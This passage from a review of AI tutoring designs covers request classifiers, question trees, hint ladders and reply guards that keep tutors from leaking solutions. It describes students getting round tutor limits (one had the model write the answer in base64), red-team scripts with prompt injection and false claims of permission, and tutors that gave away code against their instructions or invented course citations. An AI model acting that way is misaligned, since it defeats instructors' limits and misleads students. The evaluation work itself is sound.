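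Two of the three researchers worked for CourseAssist, Inc., so this was largely a company testing its own product. Only one instructor scored the answers, and Feng and colleagues don't say whether the instructor knew which system had written each one. They call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. They also deployed CourseAssist in six courses with more than 500 students and interviewed 20 users, who said it made help easier to get and gave them faster feedback on assignments. Neither the scores nor the interviews measure learning. The scores are reasonable evidence that one instructor preferred CourseAssist's answers to those of plain GPT-4, but weak evidence that intent classification in particular made the answers better.

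### Changing the classifier in a live tutor

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, has tested a change to only the classifier in its AI tutor, with real students. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*. Students bring their own problems to a feature called Tutor Me, and the classifier sorts each request into one of four types: a math problem with steps to work through, a general math or science request, help with an essay, or a general humanities request. For a math problem with steps, a separate reasoning model first works out a solution and a series of hints, which the tutor can consult.

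The team tested the classifier on 794 labeled real requests. It did better than they expected, so they tried replacing its model, GPT-4.1, with the smaller and faster GPT-4.1-mini. In the live experiment, the typical wait before a reply began fell by 14.4% (±1.3). Khan Academy also uses a language model to judge whether students think through a problem or just ask for the answer. This measure, called cognitive engagement, rose by 11.8% (±8.5).

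The smaller model probably raised engagement because it sorted requests into types differently, rather than because it understood students better. It labeled 19.1% (±4.9) more requests as math problems with steps, so more students got a tutor with prepared hints, and the share of these problems that students solved did not fall. Faster replies may have helped too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The engagement gain is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about 3% to 20%, and the study didn't test what Tutor Me users learned. Still, the result shows that a small change in how a tutor sorts requests can affect how students work with it.

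### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a tutor receives 1,000 messages, 300 of which ask for a solution. A classifier that catches 90% of these finds 270 and mistakes the other 30 for legitimate requests for help. If it also mistakes 5% of the 700 legitimate requests for solution requests, that affects another 35 messages.

The balance changes when fewer students ask for solutions. In the CodeAid sample, students asked directly for code in about one request in ten. At that rate, the same classifier would produce the results in the right-hand column.

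| Per 1,000 messages | 300 ask for a solution | 100 ask for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solution requests caught | 270 | 90 |
| Solution requests missed | 30 | 10 |
| Honest messages wrongly flagged | 35 | 45 |
| Share of flagged messages that are honest | 11% | 33% |

In the second case, a third of the students the tutor restricts have done nothing wrong. A seemingly accurate classifier can therefore wrongly restrict many students in a class where most ask honest questions.

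Students can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, a student who worded the same demand five different ways would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a student who learns which wording works will do better.

The harm from a missed request depends on what the label controls. If an "honest question" label lets the tutor give full answers, all 30 students in the first example may get a solution. A miss does much less harm when the tutor withholds solutions regardless of the label, as in Pisan's tutor, where a classification error cannot raise the help ceiling to a full solution.

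That safeguard doesn't help honest students whose messages get the wrong label. In Pisan's tests, the classifier labeled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt. The tutor allowed more debugging help for attempts than for questions, so the reply check kept cutting back useful hints. This accounted for about a third of the over-blocking that remained at that stage of testing. Pisan fixed it by allowing the extra help whenever a message labeled as a question or an attempt involved code.

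Brisson and colleagues argue that a wrong label is worse than no label, because the student gets a confident answer of the wrong kind and may never notice. If the software is unsure, it can ask the student to rephrase. That seems right for an occasional unclear message, but a tutor that asked for clarification two times out of three would drive students away. The sample configuration's reply to the binary search message avoids the choice by asking about the small case, which suits both a demand for a fix and an honest attempt.

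### Whether finer labels help

More detailed labels would let a tutor tailor its replies more closely, but they are harder to assign correctly. Savelka and colleagues split debugging requests into three kinds, according to whether the student had supplied the error, the desired outcome or both. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 70%, and the specially trained GPT-3.5's fell from 92% to 84%. The human raters also agreed less often.

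Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *Intent Matters*, tested whether labeling teachers' messages in finer detail improves a tutor's replies. The labels describe what the teacher does, not what the student wants, so the evidence about student requests is indirect. The data were conversations between teachers and simulated students about math word problems. The original labels put each teacher message into one of four groups: focusing the student, probing, telling, or general conversation. The finer set has eleven labels and separates, for example, revealing a strategy from revealing the answer.

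They trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, to write the teacher's next message from the conversation and a label. One copy was trained with a set of four labels and the other with a set of eleven. In one problem, a student had assumed without basis that a farmer owned 100 cows. The eleven-label model asked, "How did you get 100 cows?" The four-label model asked how the student had got 120 gallons of milk from 60 cows, which missed the mistaken assumption.

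Four raters compared 30 pairs of replies, and the majority preferred the eleven-label model in 17 of them (56.7%). This is a small lead from a small sample, and the raters often disagreed. The eleven-label model's replies were also more similar to the real teachers' replies. But both models received the label of the message the real teacher wrote next, and a finer label reveals more about that message. A tutoring system in real use would have to choose the label itself and would sometimes choose badly. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge this. They also didn't test the replies on students.

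A developer therefore has little reason to add a label unless the tutor will respond differently because of it. Separating "explain the steps" from "do it for me" is clearly worthwhile by that standard, but distinguishing three kinds of bug report may not be, unless the tutor will ask each student for the missing detail.

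## Breaking a problem into questions the student can answer

After a tutor identifies what kind of help the student wants, it must decide what to say about the problem. Many tutors start by splitting the problem into smaller questions, but researchers use "question decomposition" to refer to two different tasks.

In one kind of decomposition, the software splits a query into parts, looks up material for each part and composes an answer, all without the student's involvement. A student who asks why binary search is fast and why it needs a sorted list has asked two questions, and the best passages for answering them may come from different lectures. CourseAssist probably decomposed queries for this reason. In *CLASS*, Sonkar, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on Meta's LLaMA model as it answered biology test questions. Looking up passages for the whole question raised accuracy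 by 3%, and adding passages for its subproblems brought the gain to 3.5%. This kind of decomposition can make a tutor more accurate, but it would do the same for an unrestricted chatbot.

A steered tutor also needs to break a problem into smaller questions for the student to answer one at a time. The hard part is choosing the next question, and developers have tried using a list, a tree and a graph to do this.

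### A list of subproblems

CLASS is mainly a method for training a tutor to work through subproblems in order. For each of 648 learning objectives from a biology textbook, GPT-4 wrote a difficult problem and split it into subproblems, 2,198 in all. Each subproblem came with an answer, a hint, a plausible wrong answer and feedback on that wrong answer. GPT-4 also wrote mock tutoring conversations about the problems. Sonkar and colleagues then trained a small open model on this material to produce a biology tutor called SPOCK.

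On every turn, SPOCK fills in a fixed template:

1. It puts the student's message into one or more categories, such as incorrect, correct, partly correct, unclear, off topic or a question from the student.
2. It chooses an action that fits the category. For an incorrect answer, it can point out the mistake, explain it, give a hint or, after several failed attempts, provide the solution.
3. It writes down which subproblem the student is working on. This is its record of progress.
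4. It writes the reply.

When the student completes one subproblem, SPOCK moves to the next. Its only stopping rule is reaching the end of the list.

Four people with graduate-level knowledge of biology, rather than actual learners, evaluated SPOCK. They posed as students in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes and rated it from 1 to 5 on ten questions. The average ratings ranged from 3.83 to 4.83. The lowest was for whether SPOCK finished every part of an answer before asking the next question, which is the main thing a list of subproblems should ensure. With only four raters, the gap between this rating and the others may be due to chance.

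The training material also gives away answers. In the published example, the subproblem is to name the structure that captures sunlight in photosynthesis, and the wrong answer is mitochondria. The feedback describes what mitochondria do and then gives the correct answer, chloroplasts. If a tutor copied this pattern, a student could get every answer by guessing wrong once per subproblem. Biology experts judged that 99% of the feedback they sampled addressed the wrong answer, but feedback can easily do that and still give away the solution.

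### A tree that grows with the student's answers

TreeInstruct, a debugging tutor, chooses its next question based on the student's answers. In *Instruct, Not Assist*, Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give it the problem statement, the student's faulty code, a description of each bug and the corrected code. One set of prompts has a language model act as the Instructor, which asks questions, and another has a model act as the Verifier, which judges the answers.

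1. The Verifier lists the tasks that the student must complete to understand and fix the code, usually four or five. Concepts come before syntax, because understanding a concept may clear up several errors. Every task starts as "false".
2. The Instructor asks a question aimed at the first unfinished task.
3. If the answer is wrong, the Verifier explains why, and the Instructor asks a *sibling* question. This stays at the same level of the tree but rewords the question or makes it more specific.
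4. If the answer is right but the student hasn't yet shown an understanding of the task, the Instructor asks a *child* question, one level deeper.
5. If the answer shows that the student understands the task, the Verifier marks it "true" and checks whether any other tasks are now complete. The tutor asks the student to propose fixes, then starts a new tree for the next unfinished task.
6. The conversation ends when no tasks remain, or earlier if the student's fixes match all the correct ones.

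If a student gives three wrong answers in a row, the tutor supplies an answer from that level and asks its latest question again.

Applied to the binary search program, the method might produce this tree:

A model can help a student recognize when a binary search has run out of candidates by breaking the problem into smaller questions. It first asks the student to trace one pass of the search for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]` and say where `lo` and `hi` end up. Both are then at 2, so the model asks how many elements are left to check. If the student answers incorrectly, the model points out that `lo` is 0 and `hi` is 2 at the start, asks which positions that range covers, and has the student count the same way when both are 2. It then asks what the student's loop does next.

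TASK 2: Correct the loop
  Q5  What would you change?
```

Suppose the student correctly answers Q1 by saying that both variables end up at 2. This shows that the student can trace the code but not that they know when to stop, so the tutor asks the child question, Q2. The student answers that no elements are left because `lo` and `hi` have met.

This mistake is understandable because `range(0, 2)` in Python stops before 2, and the student may assume that `hi` is likewise outside the range still to search. The Instructor uses the Verifier's explanation of the error to choose Q3, which asks which positions the first range covered. The student counts positions 0, 1 and 2, applies the same rule to the second range and finds one element left. Q4 then helps the student see the contradiction, since the loop stops without checking that element. For Q5, the Verifier should accept `lo <= hi` or any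 equivalent, such as `lo < hi + 1`.

*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025) makes this kind of contradiction the goal of the conversation. It proposes that the instructor first plan a chain of inferences about a failed test case that leads students to discover for themselves which of their beliefs about the code is false. A student who only changes `<` to `<=` may keep the false belief about `hi` and make the same error in the next program.

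### Tests of TreeInstruct

Kargupta and colleagues mostly tested TreeInstruct on a simulated student, a small language model told to answer like a beginner. They compared TreeInstruct with a model that had the same information but was told only to ask Socratic questions, which lead students to find the answer themselves. Two experienced teaching assistants judged the conversations.

On 50 programs with three bugs each, the simulated student fixed 44% of syntax bugs and 67% of conceptual bugs with the simple instruction. With TreeInstruct, it fixed 43% of syntax bugs and 72% of conceptual bugs using one underlying model, and 73% and 92% using another. On an easier set of 149 programs with one bug each, the two approaches were about equally successful.

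The difference in answer leakage was clearer. On the single-bug versions of the 50 harder programs, the teaching assistants found that 41% to 45% of the simply instructed model's questions gave away a solution, compared with 4% to 12% of TreeInstruct's. This measure is somewhat lenient, because the teaching assistants did not penalize a hint containing the answer if the student was still confused after two rounds of similar questions.

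Kargupta and colleagues also report that evaluators preferred TreeInstruct to the alternatives in about 78% of comparisons. They calculated this figure from ratings they already had, so it is not additional evidence.

Removing the task list lowered the simulated student's success on three-bug programs by an average of 18 percentage points. Only about half of the tutor's questions were then relevant to the bugs, though about 96% still avoided giving away a solution. Removing the step that teaches a stuck student lowered success by 17 points, so even a tutor built around questions sometimes needs to tell the student something.

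The trial with people had only five volunteers, who each worked on six programs and took no test afterward. Two of them already knew how TreeInstruct worked, and one of these tried to make it fail while the other tried to help it succeed. The other three volunteers could not find all the bugs alone. The researchers say that all three then solved them with the tutor's guidance, but the published scores show some failures, including a syntax bug that one of the three never fixed.

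Using TreeInstruct in a course would raise other problems. It needs the correct code and a description of every bug in advance. In a check on about ten programs, the Verifier's judgments of student answers scored about 86% for verdict and explanation combined. At that rate, a ten-question conversation would include one or two faulty judgments. Some conversations repeated themselves for 20 to 30 turns when the simulated student could not grasp an idea.

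### When a question contains the answer

A question can reveal as much as a statement. If the tutor asked our student "Should the loop still run when `lo` equals `hi`?", it would obey a ban on code and direct answers. But the student could probably guess that the answer is yes, since the tutor would have little reason to ask otherwise, and the change to `<=` follows almost immediately.

*AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes a strategy in which the tutor becomes more specific each time the student fails. In its example, the tutor first asks the student to calculate the total cost, then says to add 200 and 250, and finally gives the answer, 450. After the second prompt, the student only has to do the addition. Even with the first prompt, the student no longer has to work out that the total cost is the next thing to find, and that may be the hardest part of a word problem.

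How much a question gives away therefore depends on the learning objective. The first prompt reveals nothing important if the objective is addition, but it reveals part of what the student should work out if the objective is to turn a story into a calculation.

### A graph of teaching moves

StratL, a method for controlling a tutor's strategy, lets the student decide more of the route to a solution. In *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, Puech, Macina and colleagues (2025) use it to plan what kind of move the tutor should make after each kind of student message, rather than to plan a series of questions about a problem. A language model then writes the question.

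The inputs are the problem, its solution and the conversation so far. On each turn, a language model labels the student's latest message with any that apply of 13 features, including types of mistake, requests for help and signs of low confidence. The software combines these labels with the tutor's previous intents, meaning the aims of its last message, to select the next ones. In simplified notation:

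```
next intents = φ(previous intents, labels of the latest message)
```

Here φ is a graph of rules that the researchers drew up with specialists in learning. A language model has no say in this step. Each selected intent adds a sentence to the tutor's prompt, such as an instruction to ask for a guess. The main rules are:

| What the student does | What the tutor tries to do next |
|---|---|
| Makes a mistake | Get the student to find it, then give a strong hint if it persists |
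| Asks how to solve the problem | Ask for a guess or an intuition |
| Offers an intuitive idea | Ask the student to write it mathematically |
| Asks for a particular theorem | State it |
| Shows little confidence or motivation | Give a hint |
| Finds a complete but different solution | Ask about its limits |
| Finds the expected solution | Ask the student to reflect on it, then end the conversation |

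Several rules can apply at once. A student who writes "I'm lost, can you give me the solution?" has asked for help and shown low confidence, so the tutor asks for the student's intuition and gives a hint. The tutor might ask our binary search student, "Where do you suspect the search goes wrong?"

Puech and colleagues designed these rules for productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. They cite a meta-analysis that found a benefit of 0.87 SD over traditional teaching. In one of their test problems, students see how many goals three soccer players scored each year and invent ways to measure who is most consistent, before learning about variance, the standard measure. The aim is for them to invent several measures, even poor ones, because the number of measures they invent is among the best predictors of how much they learn from the following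 lesson.

In a pilot with simulated students, StratL elicited an average of 2.34 approaches to this problem, compared with 1 for a tutor with only the basic prompt and 1.34 for a version in which a language model chose the intents. Each average comes from three conversations with a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence that developers still need rules designed by hand.

Other work offers some support for the idea. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) reports that a system in which a small separate program chose the next topic and a language model handled the dialogue outperformed leading language models working alone. It attributes their main weakness to having to manage topic order, dialogue and assessment together over a long conversation. The students in that work were also simulated. ScaffoldLM, a math tutor that Li, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Planning-Guided Tutoring with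 Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors*, likewise prepares a step-by-step teaching plan from the steps of the solution.

Puech and colleagues field-tested StratL with 17 ninth-grade students in Singapore. They randomly assigned each student to StratL or the basic prompt, and to the soccer problem or a problem about allocating seats in a legislature. The students had 15 minutes. On the soccer problem, those using StratL produced an average of 2.6 approaches, while those using the basic prompt produced no more than one. The difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

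The students who worked on the soccer problem rated StratL's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, against 2.0 for the basic prompt. Only nine students gave ratings, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but students might well dislike a tutor designed to leave them stuck for longer. One complained that the tutor kept asking them to check a correct answer. Puech and colleagues attribute such problems to labeling errors. On a small set of annotated conversations, the software's labels scored 0.77, where 1 means it found every feature and labeled none that were absent.

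The field test did not measure learning, and it did not include the lesson that is supposed to follow the struggle in productive failure, so the 0.87 SD benefit can't be credited to StratL. The test shows only that StratL can make a tutor follow a strategy it would not normally follow.

### Who does the planning

The main objection to decomposition is that a tutor that splits up a problem has done the planning that the student should learn to do. With each question about the binary search tree, the tutor makes a decision for the student. The instructor wants students to find errors by tracing a small case, but in Q1 the tutor chooses the input that exposes the bug, and in Q2 it picks out the moment in the trace that matters. A student could answer all five questions correctly and still not know how to start on the next faulty program.

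This matters less if the instructor mainly wants students to understand what `lo` and `hi` mean, because choosing the test case for them removes a distraction. It matters a lot in a general programming course, since breaking problems down is one of the skills such courses try to teach.

One reply is to fade the steps. The tutor might ask all five questions about the first faulty program, ask only for an input that makes the second one fail, and ask how the student plans to investigate the third. This fits Pea's definition of scaffolding, but the evaluations of CLASS, TreeInstruct and StratL did not test it. Each system works on one problem at a time, and fading would require a record of how much help the student had needed on earlier problems.

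A tutor can also ask the student to propose the steps. Lee, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Teaching Assistants to Program with Subgoals*, cite earlier research in which students learned more from writing their own subgoals than from ready-made ones, although they needed feedback on what they wrote. In their own study, 20 programming novices in Korea divided each task into subgoals, wrote code for each one and then combined the pieces. Half worked with human teaching assistants and half with an AI tutor based on GPT-3.5. Both kinds of tutor had instructions not to supply the subgoals.

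The AI tutor gave learners a full set of subgoals without being asked 37 times, while the human assistants never did. It also showed learners answer code 175 times, compared with 53 times for the humans. Complete beginners finished a task in 31.5 minutes on average with the AI tutor and 59.8 minutes with a human, and their scores did not differ significantly. But the beginners who had the AI tutor rated it less helpful for learning to program. One said it had provided most of the code.

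The human assistants sometimes gave too little help because they tended to accept vague subgoals and wait until the coding stage to comment. The AI tutor gave more detailed feedback, such as splitting "check if the word is a palindrome" into reversing the word and comparing the two versions. That advice is useful, but it does part of the planning for the learner. A tutor could instead ask how a computer would check for a palindrome and let the learner find the two steps.

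About a week later, seven learners returned to a problem they had already solved. All wrote correct subgoals, though some used the AI tutor to confirm or refine theirs. Newer models would probably follow the instruction more often than GPT-3.5 did, but it is unclear whether students who propose their own steps to an AI tutor become better at planning without one.

### Questions compared with reading

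*Ruffle&Riley* (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compared question-based tutoring with reading the lesson. The software uses GPT-4 to turn a lesson text into a list of questions, each with the points a good answer should cover. The learner then explains the material to Ruffle, a chatbot playing a student, which keeps asking follow-up questions until the learner has covered every point. Riley, a chatbot playing a professor, gives help on request and steps in when the learner says something wrong.

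Schmucker and colleagues ran two online studies using a 640-word biology lesson. One hundred adults completed each study, but the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or might have looked up answers, leaving 58 in the first study and 72 in the second.

In the first study, people who used Ruffle&Riley spent an average of 18 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for those who only read, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly. The second study added a pretest and questions meant to measure deeper understanding, and again found no significant difference in short-term learning.

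Ruffle&Riley users reported high engagement, and Adak and colleagues summarize the work as finding stronger engagement than reading. The first study alone does not support that summary, because engagement ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Its participants did find Ruffle&Riley more enjoyable and more helpful than two simpler chatbots that asked review questions and showed sample answers.

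The groups were small enough to hide a modest benefit, with only 21 Ruffle&Riley users and 15 readers remaining in the first study's analysis. Still, the tutor took more than four times as long as reading and didn't produce a clear gain to justify the time. The result may not carry over to programming or mathematics, since someone can learn the parts of a cell from a short text without planning a solution.

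## Limiting help on each turn and checking replies before they are sent

A model can choose a good question and still add the answer right after it. Most of the tutors described so far rely on the model that writes the reply to also follow the limits on help, even though a persistent student can argue with it. A developer can instead put the limits in separate software, as Pisan did in his data structures tutor. The software sets how much help to allow before the model writes a reply, then checks the draft before the student sees it.

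### Eight rungs of help

The tutor's hint ladder has eight rungs. The examples on the right apply them to our binary search program, whose only error is `lo < hi`.

| Rung | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You're close, and there is time to find this." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "The function should find any value in the list, including the last one." |
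| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | The slide on what `lo` and `hi` stand for |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the very next step | "What does the loop do once `lo` and `hi` are both 2?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words, without code | "Keep searching until no candidate is left." |
| H5 | Walk through a worked example of a different problem | Finished code that guesses a number by halving a range |
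| H6 | Give pseudocode with the key lines blank | The search with its loop test left out |
| H7 | Show the full solution | The corrected function |

Replies at levels H0 to H4 must not contain code, and each level from H5 upward allows more of it. The whole system uses this scale. One component picks a level as the help ceiling, others compare the draft reply with that ceiling, and Pisan's tests count how often replies stay at or below it.

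The ladder ranks kinds of help, but replies at the same level can reveal different amounts of the answer. For a fifty-line program, an H4 description leaves the student nearly all the work. For a bug with a one-character fix, the H4 example in the table comes close to the answer, and a careless H3 question could reveal it outright. Replies therefore still need a content check even when the kind of help is limited.

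### Computing the ceiling without reading the message

Pisan's policy core, the component that sets the ceiling, is ordinary code with no language model. It uses records that the student can't edit, such as how well the student has mastered each learning goal and whether an exam is in progress. It never reads the student's words, so a student can't raise the ceiling by claiming to have a teaching assistant's permission.

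In simplified form, it applies these rules:

```
1. Start from the student's mastery of the goals in this message.
   Lower mastery gives a higher ceiling. With several goals,
   use the one that allows the most help.
2. If the student has shown code, raise the ceiling to at least H4.
3. If the instructor allows full solutions, raise it to H7.
4. If a goal is under exam, lower it to almost no help.
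5. If the student is under a conduct restriction, apply that last.
```

The first rule gives the least help to the students who know the most. Pisan argues that these students gain from struggling, and research on the "expertise reversal effect" supports him. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support (by about 0.5 SD), while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from teaching with little support (by about 0.4 SD). But knowledge varies continuously, so developers can't use the meta-analysis to set the cut-offs between mastery bands, and Pisan doesn't publish his.

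The first rule might give a student with a strong record a ceiling of H2, which allows a pointer to a slide. That is little help to a student who has written most of a program and can't find the bug, since they probably understand the concept but are stuck on implementing it. The second rule therefore guarantees students who show their code a ceiling of at least H4, which allows a debugging hint in words.

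A limit of H4 is probably high enough for our student. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) found that plain-language hints were often sufficient for logic errors. Novices who had a syntax problem or didn't know what to write next usually needed example code, which Pisan's ladder doesn't allow below H5. A strong student who keeps making syntax errors could therefore be stuck at H4 when they need H5.

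The second rule also slightly weakens the claim that students can't influence the ceiling. The rule depends on whether a message contains code, which the software determines using a classifier that processes the message. A student could paste in any program to qualify for more help, but this would gain them little because H4 still rules out code in the reply.

None of these rules depends on how long the student has been stuck on the current problem. Another component of Pisan's tutor chooses a teaching move, such as an analogy or a check of understanding, based on the student's recent messages, but it can't raise the limit on help. The chemistry conversations that Ahtisham and colleagues studied suggest that time spent stuck should matter. When a student first got stuck and the tutor asked a scripted question, the student's next message was fully correct 55.5% of the time. If that failed,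 the figure was 28.1% when the tutor asked another scripted question and 39.8% when it addressed the student's error instead. The 39.8% comes from only 88 cases, and the tutor didn't choose between the two responses at random, so the errors it addressed may have been easier to fix. Still, keeping the limit low no matter how many questions have failed seems like a mistake.

Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, describes a mathematics tutor in which rule-based software decides how much help to give and the language model only puts the decision into words. The software refuses a hint until the student has made an attempt, limits the number of hints, and chooses between a minimal, medium and full hint partly based on the student's latest mistakes. It estimates mastery with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a formula that updates the probability that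 a student knows a skill after each right or wrong answer.

In 2,400 simulated runs, this tutor followed its rules 100% of the time, as expected when code applies them, compared with 62.4% for the same model working from a single prompt. But the simulated students' estimated mastery rose by 0.40 with the rules and by 0.70 without them. The tutor with rules gave 0.44 hints per conversation, and the other gave 6.8. Kadir attributes the larger gain to excessive help that inflated short-term performance. That may be right, but the results would also fit a tutor that helps too little, and this simulation provides no way to determine which explanation is correct.

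### Checking the draft

After the policy core sets the ceiling, Pisan's software writes it into the prompt of the model that talks to the student. Students can't change the ceiling by arguing with the tutor, but the model can still exceed it, so the tutor checks draft replies in two ways.

The first check is a detector, again ordinary code, that searches the draft for solutions by looking for code blocks that resemble C++ and exceed a minimum length. It also decodes encoded text, because someone once persuaded the model to write the answer in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The detector normally allows short illustrative snippets, but when the ceiling allows no code, it removes even a function's first line or a template with blanks. Students see replies as the model writes them, so the detector holds back each code block until it is complete, then releases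 or replaces it.

Pisan says the detector will miss leaked solutions that are split across several blocks, written in another programming language, or written in plain prose.

The second check, an LLM judge, can catch some of these. The software uses it only on risky turns, such as those that involve code when the ceiling forbids code. The judge receives the limits for this turn, the draft and any course passages the software retrieved. It doesn't receive the student's message, so the student can't insert instructions aimed at the judge. It returns a verdict of allow, revise or block, with a one-sentence reason.

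Pisan strongly prefers revising to blocking, because students who are refused too often may switch to an unrestricted chatbot. After a "revise" verdict, the software sends the first model a description of the problem and has it write one new draft. If the detector still finds forbidden code in the new draft, the student gets a stock reply that points to relevant material.

Hiding the student's message from the judge also hides what the student has just worked out. If our student asked "should it be `<=`?", a reply confirming this would look to the judge much like one that gave the fix away.

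Suppose our student has a strong record and a ceiling of H2. The pasted code raises the ceiling to H4, and the demand to "just fix it" doesn't lower it, because Pisan's tutor doesn't penalize bluntness. With a detector adapted to Python, three possible drafts would fare as follows.

| Draft | Detector | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The whole function, with `while lo <= hi:` | Removes the code | Should also object |
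| "You wrote less-than where you need less-than-or-equal." | Finds no code | Should ask for a revision, because the draft names the wrong symbol |
| "Search for 5 in [1, 3, 5] by hand. What does the loop do once `lo` and `hi` are both 2?" | Finds no code | Should allow it |

The second draft is almost the same as the leak from Pisan's tests mentioned earlier, in which the tutor wrote "you wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than", the reverse of our bug. That reply contained no code for the detector to remove, but a stronger model that audited the conversations afterward flagged it. Pisan then tightened the instructions for the low rungs. The tutor may point to the area of the problem and ask one leading question, but it may not name the bug, the wrong symbol or the fix.

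This rule could easily become too strict if the tutor only asks questions. In our example, the tutor could instead explain that `hi` marks the last position still to search, not the position after it. That would correct the likely misunderstanding and leave the student to work out what it means for the loop.

### Tuning the limits

Pisan set four requirements for the tutor:

- No solution code reaches a student.
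- The judge asks for revisions to at most 5% of replies to honest students seeking help with code, and the software never blocks such a reply outright.
- At least 95% of replies stay within the help ceiling under pressure.
- Nobody passes an exam by manipulating the tutor or through a grading failure.

Automatic checks cover the first and last requirements. For the other two, he sent the working tutor scripted messages from an honest student who was stuck and from characters who demanded code, falsely claimed to have permission or tried prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the model into a message. The auditing model then checked the tutor's replies against the ceiling.

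| Run | Replies to honest students marked for revision | Replies within the ceiling | Main changes since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% after correction | None |
| 2 | 43% | 96% | Gave the auditor the retrieved passages, made the detector stricter, added the H4 rule for pasted code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Banned citations of passages the software hadn't retrieved, widened the H4 rule |
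| Final | 0% | 100% | Banned naming the bug, stopped requiring sources for general programming facts |

In the first run, the tutor seemed too strict with honest students and too lax with everyone else, but this was partly a measurement error. The auditing model hadn't received the course passages the tutor cited, so it treated legitimate citations as unsupported. These mistaken complaints made up half of the apparent ceiling violations. Correcting for them raised compliance from 54% to about 77%, still well short of the requirement.

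The 43% revision rate had several causes, and an overcautious judge wasn't the main one. Sometimes the ceiling was too low for a student with a bug, and the judge correctly rejected a hint that exceeded it. After the second run, Pisan had the software record the reason for each revision and found that about two-thirds of the remaining ones involved invented citations. The instructions required the model to base every claim about the course on course material, so when the search found nothing relevant, the model invented a source. The rest came from the classifier error described earlier, which had set the ceiling too low for some students who pasted code. A more lenient judge would have lowered the 43% immediately but let the invented citations through.

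The final scores are much weaker evidence than they look. Each run had only about two dozen turns, so 96% compliance means about one failure. Even if the turns were independent, 24 successes out of 24 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. After the revision rate had reached 0%, another honest reply was revised in a further run because it didn't cite a course source for a general fact about the programming language. Pisan also kept changing the tutor in response to failures on these scripts, so the last run doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar messages. No students took part, and language models did the grading.

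The tests also detect only one form of over-blocking. The judge checks mainly for too much help, so a draft that gives too little help passes. A tutor that asked only vague questions would get a perfect score on both measures.

### What a guard costs

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, ran a larger test that also measured how helpful the replies remained. The system has five levels of permitted help:

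- asking for the student's next step
- helping with part of the problem
- stating a concept
- naming a procedure
- giving a worked answer, which requires authorization for that particular problem

The guard is code that compares each draft with a reference solution. It looks for the final answer, intermediate results, equations and decisive operations. If a draft breaks the rules for its level, the guard replaces it with a fixed reply written for that level. Unlike Pisan's tutor, the guard doesn't have the model try again.

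Kadir had Google's Gemini 3.5 answer 599 tutoring prompts and compared the results with and without the guard. Three Gemini models judged the replies without being told which condition they came from. A reply counted as a leak if at least two of the three labeled it as one. The last column shows results for a separate, stricter version of the guard.

| | No guard | Guard | Strictest guard |
|---|---|---|---|
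| Replies replaced | 0 | 503 (84%) | 581 (97%) |
| Leaks, by majority | 181 (30%) | 11 (2%) | 0 |
| Replies flagged by at least one judge | 392 | 254 | 237 |
| Average helpfulness, from 1 to 2 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.30 |

The helpfulness scale runs only from 1 to 2, so a loss of 0.53 points is more than half of the range. The replies' average rating fell from close to the top of the scale to below the middle, equivalent to a drop from about 4.7 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

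The guard replaced 503 replies, although a majority of the judges had found leaks in only 181. Even if it caught all 181, at least 322 of the replies it replaced were ones most judges had accepted, including at least 111 that no judge had flagged. The guard reacts to surface features such as an intermediate number or an equation, which a good hint may also contain.

Kadir added a second filter after the code check, a language model that checked each draft against the whole conversation. It blocked only two more replies and made no reliable difference to leaks or helpfulness. It couldn't restore the good replies that the code had already rejected.

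A different model or prompt may be worth trying before accepting the drawbacks of a guard. Gemini 2.5, with a tutoring prompt and no guard, leaked in only 19 of the 599 cases and scored 1.90 for helpfulness. It was rated much more helpful than the guarded tutor and leaked in only a few more cases, but this wasn't a controlled comparison because both the model and the prompt were different.

The guard reduced helpfulness less in a second experiment, which Kadir planned in advance. Scripted attackers tried to extract answers in 480 conversations about 40 new problems. The guard, which now included the language model check, reduced leaks identified by a majority of judges from 42 to 8 and lowered helpfulness by 0.19 points.

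These leak counts depend heavily on the judges. In the second experiment, one Gemini model flagged 275 of the 480 unguarded conversations and another flagged 16. Kadir also had three people rate a separate sample of replies with and without the guard. By majority, they found leaks in 32 of 117 original replies and 16 of 119 released ones, so the guard roughly halved the rate. The panel of models caught only about 5 of those 48 leaks, though it rarely flagged a reply that the people accepted. The raters often disagreed with one another, but their ratings suggest that the fall from 181 to 11 may overstate how many leaks the guard prevents. All three found the released replies less helpful than the originals, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

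Kadir's work also shows that rules tuned on a fixed set of examples, as Pisan's were, can fail on new cases. After a revision, an early version of the code check classified all 200 development cases correctly, but it caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases that tested encoded answers.

### Why both failures need reporting

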